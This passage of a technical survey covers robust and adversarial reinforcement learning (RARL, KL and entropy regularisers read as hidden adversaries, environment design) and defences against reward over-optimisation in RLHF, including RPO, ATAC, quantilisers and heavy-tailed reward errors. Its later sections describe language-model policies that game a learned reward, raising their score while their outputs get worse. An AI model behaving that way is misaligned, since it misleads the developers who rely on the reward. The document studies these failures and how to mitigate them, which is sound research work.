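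During training, a trained adversary can expose a policy to errors it must handle. Penalizing the policy or training it in a random mix of simulated environments takes less computation. Some penalties match the worst case exactly, as with linear classifiers, but each penalty corresponds to its own uncertainty set, which may not include the errors that matter.

### Training against a disturbing force

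*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats every mismatch between simulator and reality as an extra force. More friction, for instance, acts like a push against the direction of motion. The paper's method, RARL, trains a second policy, the adversary, that pushes on chosen points of the simulated robot, such as its feet. At every step, both policies observe the state and act. The main policy, the protagonist, receives the reward r, and the adversary receives −r.

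The protagonist and the adversary take turns learning, starting with the protagonist. Each updates for several rounds while the other is frozen. Freezing the adversary permanently would have taken less compute, but Pinto and colleagues warned that the protagonist could then overfit to that adversary's particular pushes.

"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) trained 50 policies per task with an adversary and 50 without. Even when tested without disturbances, the best RARL policy scored higher on two of five tasks (5,444 against 5,093 for a running robot, and 5,854 against 5,418 for a walking one) and about the same on the other three. The paper then froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it, an adaptive attack, and the RARL policies were more robust. They also performed better when mass and friction changed, although the adversary in training had only applied forces.

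The limit on the adversary's force determines the size of the uncertainty set. RARL is ordinary training when that limit is zero. If the adversary is too strong, the protagonist can never succeed, and the policy can even end up less robust. Pinto and colleagues noted that very large forces make learning unstable. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that, for machines that are hard to keep upright, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable controller.

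### Instability in a system with one variable

The alternating updates can fail on systems far simpler than a walking robot. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied linear-quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and the players' actions, and the cost is quadratic. In their smallest example, the state is a single number x. The protagonist applies the control u = −Kx, the adversary applies the disturbance w = −Lx, and each learns one number, K or L. The state then evolves as

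$$x_{t+1} = (2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L)\,x_t$$

If the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, x shrinks towards 0 and the system is stable. Otherwise x does not settle, and outside that range it grows without limit. Each step costs x² + u² − 2.0736w², which the protagonist wants to keep low and the adversary wants to raise. The last term charges the adversary for its effort. Starting from x = 1, the total cost of a stable system is the sum of a geometric series:

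$$C(K,L) = \frac{1 + K^2 - 2.0736\,L^2}{1-(2.7+0.45K+0.15L)^2}$$

The solution of the game is K = −5.50 and L = 0.88, where the factor is 0.36. If training starts at K = −4.6 and L = 0, the factor is 0.63, so the system is stable. With K held fixed, the adversary raises L, and the factor reaches 1 at L = 2.47. The numerator is still positive there, so the cost grows without limit as L approaches 2.47, and nothing in the adversary's objective stops it from raising L further. Zhang and colleagues observed the updates entering the unstable region, where the cost is undefined and learning cannot continue.

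A better starting point does not solve the problem by itself. At K = −6.6, the adversary has a finite best reply, L = −2.56, because the penalty for pushing hard enough to destabilise the system would exceed the damage. But if the protagonist then trains for long enough against that frozen adversary, the protagonist destabilises the system. The penalty on the adversary's effort lowers the total cost, and a frozen adversary pushes harder as x grows. Once K rises above −3.55, the formula's numerator is negative, so the protagonist can lower its cost indefinitely by letting x grow. The system becomes unstable at K = −2.92.

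Zhang and colleagues proved that training converges under two conditions. First, the starting K must be robustly stabilising, which means that the system is stable without a disturbance and that, starting from x = 0, any disturbance causes less cost than the adversary's penalty for using it. Second, the adversary must restart from L = 0 and find its best reply before every small step of the protagonist. K then approaches the solution with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N after N steps, and every K along the way is robustly stabilising. Fully solving the inner loop removes the circling, as it does in the game xy.

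To find such a starting point, Zhang and colleagues took any K that was stable without a disturbance and used gradient steps to lower the worst-case ratio of the damage a disturbance does to the penalty for using it, until that ratio fell below 1. After they repaired K = −4.6 this way, training converged quickly even when the players alternated single steps. Other schedules also usually worked from a robustly stabilising start, but they found exceptions and had no proof of convergence for those schedules.

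### Steadier critics and a restrained adversary

A walking robot controlled by a neural network has no comparably simple test for a safe starting point, so later work tries to make the training itself more stable. One approach is to improve the critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow an action, because its estimates go out of date as the adversary changes. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains several critics in parallel and combines their estimates, allowing more optimism early in training and less later. On simulated robots, it had better average performance, stability and efficiency than QARL, an earlier method that starts with a less rational adversary and gradually makes it more rational.

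The same group then changed the adversary's goal. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), they found that an ordinary adversary kept a simulated walker close to the ground and barely moving for much of its training, so the walker learned little about walking. Their method, RACER, gives the adversary a reward of −(r + R(s)), where R(s) rises as the robot's height, speed or balance passes a danger threshold, so the adversary loses reward when the robot is already in danger.

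In five runs on a running task, restraining the adversary in dangerous states gave substantially higher and steadier rewards than ignoring the danger. Attacking harder in those states severely destabilised training. RACER also penalises disagreement between its learning algorithm's two critics. The algorithm uses the lower of their estimates, so large disagreements make it systematically undervalue actions. With both changes, RACER outperformed strong robust baselines on several control tasks.

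With a restrained adversary, the game is no longer zero-sum. The adversary avoids the states in which a further push would do the most harm, such as when a robot is already stumbling, but a real gust of wind may hit the robot at that moment. RACER's higher scores suggest that the protagonist learns more from a restrained adversary, but it no longer trains against the worst case over all pushes of a given size.

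### A penalty with a hidden adversary

Some objectives include an adversary implicitly, so none has to be trained. For example, an agent can maximise an exponential utility, which gives bad outcomes much more weight than an ordinary average does. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* uses the equivalence between this objective and a zero-sum game against a hypothetical adversary, and studies the linear-quadratic case.

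A more common objective penalises the policy π for straying from a default policy π₀. Developers use it, among other things, to keep a language model close to its original behaviour. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the policies are identical and grows as they differ. In a single state, the agent maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

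where a small β makes the penalty heavy. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that this objective equals the policy's worst-case reward against an adversary who may subtract Δr(a) from the reward of each action, provided that

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta\,\Delta r(a)} \le 1$$

The equality takes only a few lines to prove. For any change that the adversary may make,

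$$\sum_a \pi(a)\Big[\beta\,\Delta r(a) - \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\Big] = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta\Delta r(a)}}{\pi(a)} \;\le\; \log\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta\Delta r(a)} \;\le\; 0$$

The first inequality holds because an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, and the second is the adversary's constraint. Rearranging shows that the expected loss, the sum of π(a)Δr(a), is at most the KL penalty. The adversary reaches this maximum with

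$$\Delta r(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

which the constraint allows, because the sum of π₀(a)·π(a)/π₀(a) is 1. The worst attack therefore lowers the reward of actions that the agent takes more often than the default policy does, and raises the reward of actions that it takes less often.

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the uncertainty set with two actions that have rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. In one case, the default policy π₀ picks each action half the time. With β = 1, the best policy is proportional to π₀(a)e^(r(a)), so it picks the better action with probability 0.574. The worst attack lowers that action's reward by 0.139 and raises the other's by 0.161. Both rewards are then 0.961, so the agent cannot gain by changing its policy. The table compares this policy with two alternatives, each facing its own worst attack.

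| Policy | Probability of the better action | Expected reward, no attack | Expected reward, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the better action | 1.000 | 1.100 | 0.407 |
| Best under the KL penalty | 0.574 | 0.972 | 0.961 |
| Default | 0.500 | 0.950 | 0.950 |

The penalised policy earns 0.128 less reward when there is no attack and 0.554 more when there is. At β = 10, the penalty is a tenth as heavy, and the best policy picks the better action 95% of the time. The worst attack on it can lower that action's reward by only 0.064, so a light penalty protects only against small errors in the reward.

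### What the penalty leaves out

The constraint on the adversary depends only on β and the default policy, both of which the developer may have chosen for other reasons. If the adversary concentrates on one action, it can lower that action's reward by at most (1/β)log(1/π₀(a)). With β = 1, this limit is 6.9 for an action that the default policy takes once in a thousand times, but 0.01 for an action that it takes 99% of the time. This suits an agent that estimates rewards by watching the default policy, since it has little information about rare actions. However, the penalty gives almost no protection if the reward is wrong for an action that the default policy takes almost every time.

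The adversary also cannot lower the reward of every action in a state, because every term in the constraint would then exceed π₀(a) and the sum would exceed 1. In a task with many states, the penalty therefore does not protect the agent against a state where every action gives less reward than it expects. A search over reward functions could include this case if the developer allowed for it.

Many algorithms reward entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, instead of penalising KL divergence. With n actions, the entropy equals log n minus the KL divergence from the uniform policy. The two objectives therefore differ only by a constant and produce the same policy, but the constant changes the guarantee. In the two-action example, the objective with an entropy bonus is 1.65, which is higher than either reward, and the matching worst-case rewards are also 1.65. Brekelmans and colleagues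 point out that the guarantee from the entropy version covers only increases in reward and excludes the original reward function. They recommend analysing such policies with the KL version.

### Entropy and changed dynamics

An error in the simulator changes where an action leads, which the reward guarantee does not cover. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, extended it to such errors. Let p(s′|s,a) be the dynamics, meaning the probability of moving from state s to s′ after action a. Let J(π; p, r) be the expected total reward plus the policy's entropy over T steps. If all rewards are positive,

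$$\min_{\tilde p}\; J(\pi;\tilde p, r) \;\ge\; \exp\big(J(\pi; p, \bar r) + \log T\big), \qquad \bar r = \tfrac{1}{T}\log r + \mathcal{H}[s'\,|\,s,a]$$

The adversary may choose any dynamics p̃ within a budget. Dynamics use more of the budget if transitions that were likely in training become improbable. The adversary can make large changes in a few states or small changes in many. With a finite number of actions, the budget is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode, so a more random policy has a guarantee against a wider range of changes.

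To get this guarantee for a reward r, the agent must train on a different reward, r̄, which combines the logarithm of r with a term H. The logarithm makes low rewards count for more, and H favours actions with unpredictable results, which an adversary finds harder to exploit. Calculating H requires knowing the dynamics, unless the noise is the same everywhere, in which case H is constant and can be dropped. An agent trained on r itself with an entropy bonus has a guarantee for some other reward.

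The result also gives only a lower bound, so the true worst case may be much better, and maximising the bound does not necessarily maximise the worst case. Eysenbach and Levine could not establish whether their uncertainty set covers the sets that control engineers normally use.

The experiments went better than those limits suggest. On simulated robots with altered masses, training with a large entropy bonus did at least as well as two methods that train against an adversary, and it was much simpler. In another test, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search found the worst hole position for each trained policy. When the hole could move only slightly, policies trained with and without the bonus succeeded almost every time. When it could move 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the policy trained with the bonus succeeded, and beyond that both failed.

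The policy trained with the entropy bonus had learned many routes to the hole, while the one trained without it always took the same route. Adding random noise to a policy after training can also produce several routes, but less safely. In a navigation task, noise helped an ordinary policy get around a new obstacle only by sending it through heavily penalized areas. The entropy-trained policy acted less randomly near those areas than elsewhere. In another test, an object moved in the middle of an episode, and only the largest entropy bonus protected against bigger disturbances.

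### Uncertain transitions add a second penalty

An exact penalty for errors in the dynamics has to depend on how much future reward those errors could affect. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) derived one in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* for Markov decision processes (MDPs), a standard model of reinforcement learning in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In each state, the adversary may change the list of rewards by a Euclidean distance of at most α_r and the table of transition probabilities by at most α_P.

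Let v(s′) be the value function, which gives the total reward that the agent can expect after reaching s′, and let γ be the discount, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A change of q(s′,a) in the transition probabilities alters the expected future reward by γ times the sum of π(a)v(s′)q(s′,a). This sum is linear in q, so the worst change points directly against the numbers π(a)v(s′), just as the worst attack on a linear classifier points against its weights. The length of that list of numbers is ‖π‖‖v‖. Adding the loss from the worst change in the rewards gives a total penalty of

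$$\alpha_r\,\|\pi_s\| \;+\; \gamma\,\alpha_P\,\|v\|\,\|\pi_s\|$$

where π_s is the list of action probabilities in state s. The value function changes as the agent learns, so training has to recompute the penalty at every update, but a formula replaces the search.

In evaluating one policy on a grid of 25 squares, the penalty gave the same values as a solver that searched for the worst case, but took 0.02 seconds instead of 54.8. Ordinary evaluation took 0.008 seconds. Finding the best policy took 0.03 seconds with the penalty and 118.6 with the solver.

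Derman and colleagues proved convergence only for small errors in the dynamics. Their proof requires α_P to be less than (1 − γ)/(γ√n), where n is the number of states. With 10,000 states and γ = 0.99, that limit is about 0.0001. In effect, α_P must also be no larger than the smallest transition probability, which is zero in most physical tasks because a robot cannot reach every position in a single step.

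The penalty can also be too large, because the adversary is allowed to change the transition probabilities so that they no longer add up to 1. Suppose each of 25 states has a value of 10. Moving to the wrong state then loses no value, but the transition penalty is still 0.45 for γ = 0.9, α_P = 0.01 and a policy that always takes the same action.

Real errors also tend to be correlated across states, which the formula doesn't account for. A slippery floor changes the dynamics in every state in the same way, while this adversary chooses a separate change for each state. A radius large enough to include the slippery floor therefore also includes many combinations of changes that no floor could produce. An adversary that controls only the friction would be a closer match, but it has no such simple formula.

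### Random environments and designed ones

Domain randomisation draws friction, weight, wall layout or other settings at random for each training episode, and the agent maximises its average reward across episodes. Developers can choose settings that match the errors they expect, and training has no second learner to make it unstable. But random draws seldom include the worst case, so the worst case hardly affects the average.

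Unsupervised environment design has an adversary choose the settings, which together make up a level. An adversary that simply minimises the agent's reward can build a maze with the goal walled off, from which the agent learns nothing. Regret avoids this by comparing the agent's policy π with the best policy for the same level. If U_θ(π) is the reward that π earns on level θ, and π*_θ is the best policy there, the problem becomes

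$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \big[\,U_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - U_\theta(\pi)\,\big]$$

Suppose the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The regret is 0 on the walled-off maze, where even the best policy earns 0, and on any maze that the agent always solves. On a solvable maze where the agent succeeds 20% of the time, the regret is 0.8, so the adversary chooses that maze over the others. If the game reaches its solution, the agent's highest regret on any level is as low as possible.

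Regret is hard to calculate because the best policy for each level is unknown. In 2020, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues proposed a method called PAIRED to estimate it. A level designer builds a maze, and two agents, a protagonist and an antagonist, try to solve it. The estimated regret is the antagonist's reward minus the protagonist's. The designer and the antagonist learn to raise this difference and the protagonist learns to lower it, which favours mazes that are solvable but too hard for the protagonist. If both agents fail on a solvable maze, the estimate is 0 although the true regret is high. PAIRED also trains three networks at once, and its guarantee holds only if they reach the solution of the game.

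Later methods replaced the designer with a scoring rule. Prioritised Level Replay generates random levels, scores each by estimated regret and trains repeatedly on those with high scores. ACCEL also creates new levels by making small random changes to high-scoring ones. One common score is the best reward the agent has earned on a level minus the reward its critic predicts. Another averages how far results exceed the critic's predictions.

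### Testing the scores

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested whether these scores find useful levels. They used JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot navigates to a goal using distance sensors, and collected 2,500 levels spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 1. The score based on the best past reward rose slightly with the success rate, so it tended to favour levels that the robot could already solve. The other score was weakly related to how much the robot could still learn, but varied so much that it also gave high priority to solved levels. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic is the cause, because it cannot predict rewards well when the robot sees only part of its surroundings.

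Their alternative, Sampling for Learnability, chooses levels without a critic. If the agent solves a level with probability p, the level's learnability is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9, and 0 for levels that the agent always or never solves. By default, the method runs the current policy on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. It trains on an equal mix of these and new random levels for 50 updates, then selects a new set. The method still searches against the current model, but this is much simpler than training an adversary.

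To compare the methods, the researchers ran each trained policy ten times on each of 10,000 random solvable levels. They then reran each policy on the levels where it had done worst and reported its success rate from the new runs, so that bad luck in the first runs would not distort the result. In single-robot JaxNav, the methods, including plain domain randomisation, did about equally well on average across all the levels. On the worst levels, Sampling for Learnability did better than domain randomisation, Prioritised Level Replay and ACCEL. It also did best on the worst levels of Minigrid, a standard set of mazes, although most methods did similarly well on hand-designed test mazes.

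The weakness seems to lie in the regret estimates, not regret itself. In single-robot JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues trained a policy using a near-exact measure of regret, the failure rate on levels known to be solvable, and it performed as well as Sampling for Learnability. Selecting levels by failure rate worked poorly when unsolvable levels were included, because it favoured levels that no policy could solve. With several robots, where regret was hard to measure, the methods based on estimated regret did no better than domain randomisation, and Sampling for Learnability beat them all.

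A solvable level on which the agent always fails has the highest possible regret but a learnability of 0, so the agent trains on it only if it appears among the random levels. Learnability also assumes a deterministic environment in which every attempt either succeeds or fails. The test levels were randomly generated, so a search targeting each trained policy might still find levels on which it performs worse.

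## Caution about a learned reward: imitation terms, ensembles and quantilisation

A developer can write down a roughly correct reward for a robot, but nobody can write down what makes a good answer to an arbitrary question. Developers of language models therefore learn the reward from people's judgements, and its errors can be large. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A reward model learns to score the preferred response higher, and training then adjusts the language model (the policy) to earn high scores.

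Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person prefers response a¹ to response a⁰ with probability σ(r(a¹) − r(a⁰)), where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A response that scores one point higher is therefore preferred 73% of the time. The learned scores can be accurate for responses like those in the data. But training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, and some responses score highly only because the reward model overrates them. Reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking, occurs when the score keeps rising while the responses get worse.

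The policy therefore acts as an attacker on the reward model, although nobody designed it to. A min-max defence adds an adversary that chooses the reward function, and the developer looks for the policy that does best under the worst reward function consistent with the comparisons. This is a form of pessimism, because it treats responses as bad when the data contain little information about them.

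### From a worst-case reward to an imitation term

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, wrote this defence as a game and then removed the adversary by algebra. Their game is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,a^1)-r(x,a^0)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+L_D(r)\Big\}$$

Here x is a prompt, a¹ is a response from the policy π, and a⁰ is a response from a baseline policy, such as the preferred responses in the dataset. The baseline's reward is subtracted because comparisons can be used to infer only differences in reward. L_D(r) is the loss of the reward function r on the comparison data. It penalises the adversary for contradicting people's choices, and a larger η weakens that penalty. The KL term, with weight β, keeps π close to π_ref, the model before this stage of training.

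The first step is to exchange the max and the min, so that the adversary chooses a reward function first and the policy responds to it. This changes the solution in many games, but Liu and colleagues proved that it doesn't here if the set of reward functions meets certain conditions, and that the policy that solves the exchanged game also solves the original one.

After the exchange, the inner problem is to maximise a known reward minus a KL penalty. Its solution has a formula:

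$$\pi_r(a|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}}{Z_r(x)}, \qquad r(x,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)}+\beta\log Z_r(x)$$

Z_r(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the highest value the policy can reach is the average of β log Z_r(x). The second formula is the first one rearranged, and it expresses the reward through the policy that is best for it. Putting it back into the game cancels every Z_r, because L_D depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt. What remains, apart from a constant, is a single loss for the language model's parameters θ:

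$$\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a^0|x)\big]\;+\;L_D\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)$$

The first term, the imitation term, is the ordinary supervised training loss on the baseline's responses. The second is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues call the sum regularised preference optimisation (RPO). Developers had already combined the two losses, and the derivation gives a reason for doing so, because under the stated conditions the imitation term has the same effect as an adversary that chooses the reward.

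Their smallest example has no prompt and three possible responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The dataset holds one comparison, in which a beat b. Since π_ref gives a and b the same probability, the DPO loss is log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β). Any policy with π(b) = 0 and π(a) > 0 minimises this loss, so DPO does not determine the probability of c.

| Policy | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of c | Expected true reward |
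|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.675 |
| One solution of DPO | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| RPO | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

The DPO solution in the table fits the data perfectly but is worse than the model it started from. RPO adds a multiple of −log π(a), which is zero only when π(a) = 1. Always giving a is the cautious choice in the game because no comparison involves c, so the adversary can lower c's reward as far as its range allows without fitting the comparisons any worse. It can't hurt a policy that always gives a, the baseline response, because the difference r(a¹) − r(a⁰) is then zero for every reward function.

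In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two chat models with about 7 billion parameters, using η = 0.005 and the preferred responses as the baseline. The probability of those responses fell throughout training under DPO but stayed notably higher with the imitation term. GPT-4 judged the outputs on 150 prompts per model, and RPO's win rate over DPO was 56% for one model and 54% for the other. Chance could explain either result at that sample size. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10, RPO got 7.38 against 7.28 for DPO, and 7.92 against 7.69. The gains are small, but all of them favour RPO. Neither comparison included a policy trained against an explicit adversarial reward, so we can't calculate from them what share of the adversary's benefit the imitation term recovers.

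### What the equivalence and the guarantee require

Exchanging max and min requires a compact set of reward functions and an objective that is convex-like in r. Convex-like means, roughly, that for any blend of two reward functions in the set, the set contains a third that is at least as good for the adversary as the blend, whatever the policy. Linear reward models satisfy this. The functions that one neural network can represent generally don't form a convex set, so the equivalence isn't guaranteed for real reward models and serves mainly as motivation.

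A separate result bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of any chosen competitor. It assumes that the true reward is in the set and takes values between 0 and R, and that the data cover the competitor. The coverage coefficient C compares the average error in reward differences on the competitor's responses with the typical error on the dataset. C is at most the largest ratio, over all pairs of responses, of how often the competitor and the baseline produce a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. If the data lack a pair that the two can produce, that ratio is infinite and may give no protection.

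With N comparisons, the shortfall is at most proportional to C²/√N, apart from smaller terms. If C is ten times as large, C² is a hundred times as large, so the developer needs 10,000 times as many comparisons for the same bound. The bound also contains a factor of (1 + e^R)², which exceeds 22,000 at R = 5. The bound is therefore useful for predicting how the error shrinks with more comparisons, but much less useful for estimating its size.

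Partial coverage is enough if it includes the best response. In the example above, the data need to cover a but not c. If the data had left out a instead, pessimism would have steered the policy away from the best response.

### An adversarial critic against two fixed penalties

Offline reinforcement learning has the same problem. An agent learns from a fixed record of another policy's actions and cannot try anything itself, so its critic may badly overestimate an action that rarely appears in the record. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made the critic the adversary. Let f(s, a) be the critic's estimate of the total reward after action a in state s, and let f(s, π) be its average over the policy's actions. The policy π tries to raise, and the critic to lower,

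$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,f)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{data}}\big[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)\big]$$

The critic's loss also includes a penalty, weighted by λ, for estimates that don't match the recorded rewards and transitions. The method, ATAC, therefore compares the policy with the one that collected the data, using the least favourable critic that still roughly fits that data.

For every λ ≥ 0, this guarantees that the highest-scoring policy performs at least as well as the policy that collected the data. The correct critic for π incurs no penalty, and under it ℒ equals π's true advantage over the data-collecting policy, up to a constant factor. The adversary can only lower that value, so the score never overstates the advantage. The data-collecting policy scores exactly zero under every critic, so the highest score is at least zero, and the policy that achieves it has a non-negative advantage. The proof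 assumes unlimited data, a set of critics that includes the correct one, and a set of policies that includes the data-collecting one.

Two well-known methods use fixed terms instead. TD3+BC keeps an ordinary critic and penalises the policy for the squared distance between its action and the recorded one. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a term to the critic's loss that lowers the critic's estimates for actions outside the data. Cheng and colleagues compared them on D4RL, a standard benchmark on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The table averages their scores over three simulated robots.

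| Source of the data | Data-collecting policy | TD3+BC | CQL | ATAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.4 | 7.5 | 17.7 | 9.4 |
| Partly trained policy | 48.9 | 74.0 | 68.5 | 76.2 |
| Everything recorded while training that policy | 18.9 | 33.3 | 42.5 | 81.0 |
| Partly trained policy and expert, mixed | 70.5 | 103.7 | 90.7 | 107.0 |

TD3+BC achieved 0.92 of ATAC's improvement over the data-collecting policy in the second row and 0.91 in the fourth, but only 0.23 in the third. The third row's dataset contains a lot of poor behaviour from early in training, and the imitation term pulls the policy towards every recorded action, including the poor ones. The comparison somewhat favours ATAC. The other methods' scores come from their own papers, which may have used earlier releases of the data, and Cheng and colleagues chose λ for each dataset by testing policies in the simulator, which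 an offline learner normally cannot do.

ATAC needs no additional network, since the other two methods also train critics, but its training is slow and needs care. The policy's learning rate was a thousandth of the critic's, so that the critic, which is the adversary, could keep up, and each run took 2 million updates. On one of the random datasets, CQL scored 35.4 and ATAC 3.9, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to a learning rate too low for training to converge. They also had to cap the size of the critic's weights and design a new loss to keep its estimates stable. Even then, the last policy was not always the best. On one hopping-robot dataset it scored 85.6, while the best of nine saved versions scored 102.8.

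Pessimism of either kind failed on data from people controlling a robotic hand. In a pen-turning task, the recorded behaviour scored 207.8, ATAC 53.1 and CQL 37.5. None of the methods matched the recorded behaviour on any such dataset. Cheng and colleagues suspect that their set of policies could not represent what the people did, in which case even copying them, the safe option, was impossible.

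### Quantilisers

Imitation terms limit how far a policy moves from trusted behaviour on average, while a quantiliser limits this for each action. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilisers as a compromise between a human and a maximiser (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The developer supplies a trusted distribution D over actions, such as those people would take, weighted by likelihood. The quantiliser ranks these actions by the available score, keeps the top fraction q of the probability mass, and samples an action from that part of D.

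Within the top fraction, each action becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action gets probability zero. (An action on the boundary gets something in between.) So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be any cost that the score leaves out, and let C be its average under D. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)=\frac{C}{q}$$

Suppose a disaster has a cost of 1 and people in this position cause one disaster in every thousand attempts, so C = 0.001. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser's expected cost is at most 0.1, which means it causes a disaster at most one time in ten. It reaches that limit if every disastrous action scores in the top 1%, because those actions then make up a tenth of the probability it samples from. The developer doesn't need to know what the disaster is, but does need a baseline that is already very safe. If people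 caused a disaster one time in a hundred, the bound would be 1 and would guarantee nothing.

A quantiliser is also the exact solution of a game in which an adversary chooses any cost function whose average under D is at most C. Against a strategy S, the adversary does best by putting the whole cost on the action with the highest ratio S(a)/D(a), which makes the expected cost C times that ratio. To keep the expected cost at or below C/q, a strategy must therefore keep every ratio at or below 1/q. The highest-scoring strategy under that cap gives each action 1/q times its probability under D, starting from the top of the ranking and stopping when the total reaches 1. This strategy is the quantiliser, and finding it requires no search over cost functions. A plain maximiser's expected cost has no such limit, because it may choose an action that D never takes.

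Language-model developers use a similar method called best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the model and returns the one with the highest score. A response can be returned only if at least one draw produced it, so its probability is at most n times its original probability. Here n corresponds to the 1/q in quantilisation.

The guarantee depends on what the score leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, calls the missing part the implicit reward and assumes only that the demonstrations do not do too badly on it. If the implicit reward has an upper limit, as it does when it consists of penalties, a quantiliser has the best possible guarantee. If it has only a lower limit, either plain imitation or plain maximisation has a better guarantee than a quantiliser. If it has no limits, only imitation has any guarantee, because the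 rejected actions may have had large hidden benefits that offset hidden harms in the remaining ones.

Carey also built three tasks with misleading scores, among them a pinball game in which an agent can earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball. Quantilisers beat a reward-maximising agent on all three, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on a hopping robot, at q = 0.01. On pinball, the one task where the theory applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The bound covers the ideal distribution Q, while Carey's quantilisers were networks trained to copy only the top-scoring fraction q of the demonstrations. The pinball dataset had 380 demonstrations, so at q = 0.25 a network had about 95 to learn from.

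MIRI lists repeated decisions among the weaknesses of quantilisation. If an agent quantilises each of n steps separately, a whole sequence of actions can become 1/qⁿ times as likely, which is a million times for q = 0.01 and three steps. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, but it assumes that costs are independent.

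### When the reward error has a heavy tail

A KL penalty, the usual safeguard in RLHF, restricts the policy less than a quantiliser does. It penalises the average logarithm of π(a)/π_ref(a), so a policy can make a few responses enormously more likely for only a small penalty, if it still gives them rarely. Whether this matters depends on how extreme the reward model's errors can be.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split the score into U = V + X, where V is the true quality of a response and X is the error. A quantity has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−kt) as t grows. They proved that if the score has a heavy tail under the reference model, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence from that model arbitrarily close to zero. If the error causes the heavy tail and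 quality has a light tail, such policies are on average no better than the reference model.

Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A policy raises the chance of a score above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its average score rises by at least 10, while its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.02. If it aims for scores above a million instead, it needs only one such response in 100,000 for the same gain, and the divergence falls to 0.0003. If the tail were light, with a chance of e^(−t) of a score above t, the first change would have a divergence of about 10. The duality between KL penalties and reward adversaries also fails when the error is heavy-tailed, because such error is outside the adversary's budget at every penalty weight.

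Kwa and colleagues found the opposite when the error is light-tailed and independent of quality. If quality has no upper limit, the best policy's average quality grows without limit as the penalty gets weaker. They then looked for heavy tails in real reward models. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha on text written by a chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. A search for high-scoring token sequences found only modest scores, on text that the chat model would almost never write. Using the best sequence in 1% of responses would raise the average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.35, though stronger searches might find worse cases.

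The independence assumption is less well supported. Kwa and colleagues point to experiments from 2023 in which optimising small reward models eventually lowered the true reward. If those models also had light tails, as the ones Kwa and colleagues tested seem to, the drop probably occurred because responses with large errors tend to be bad in other ways. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

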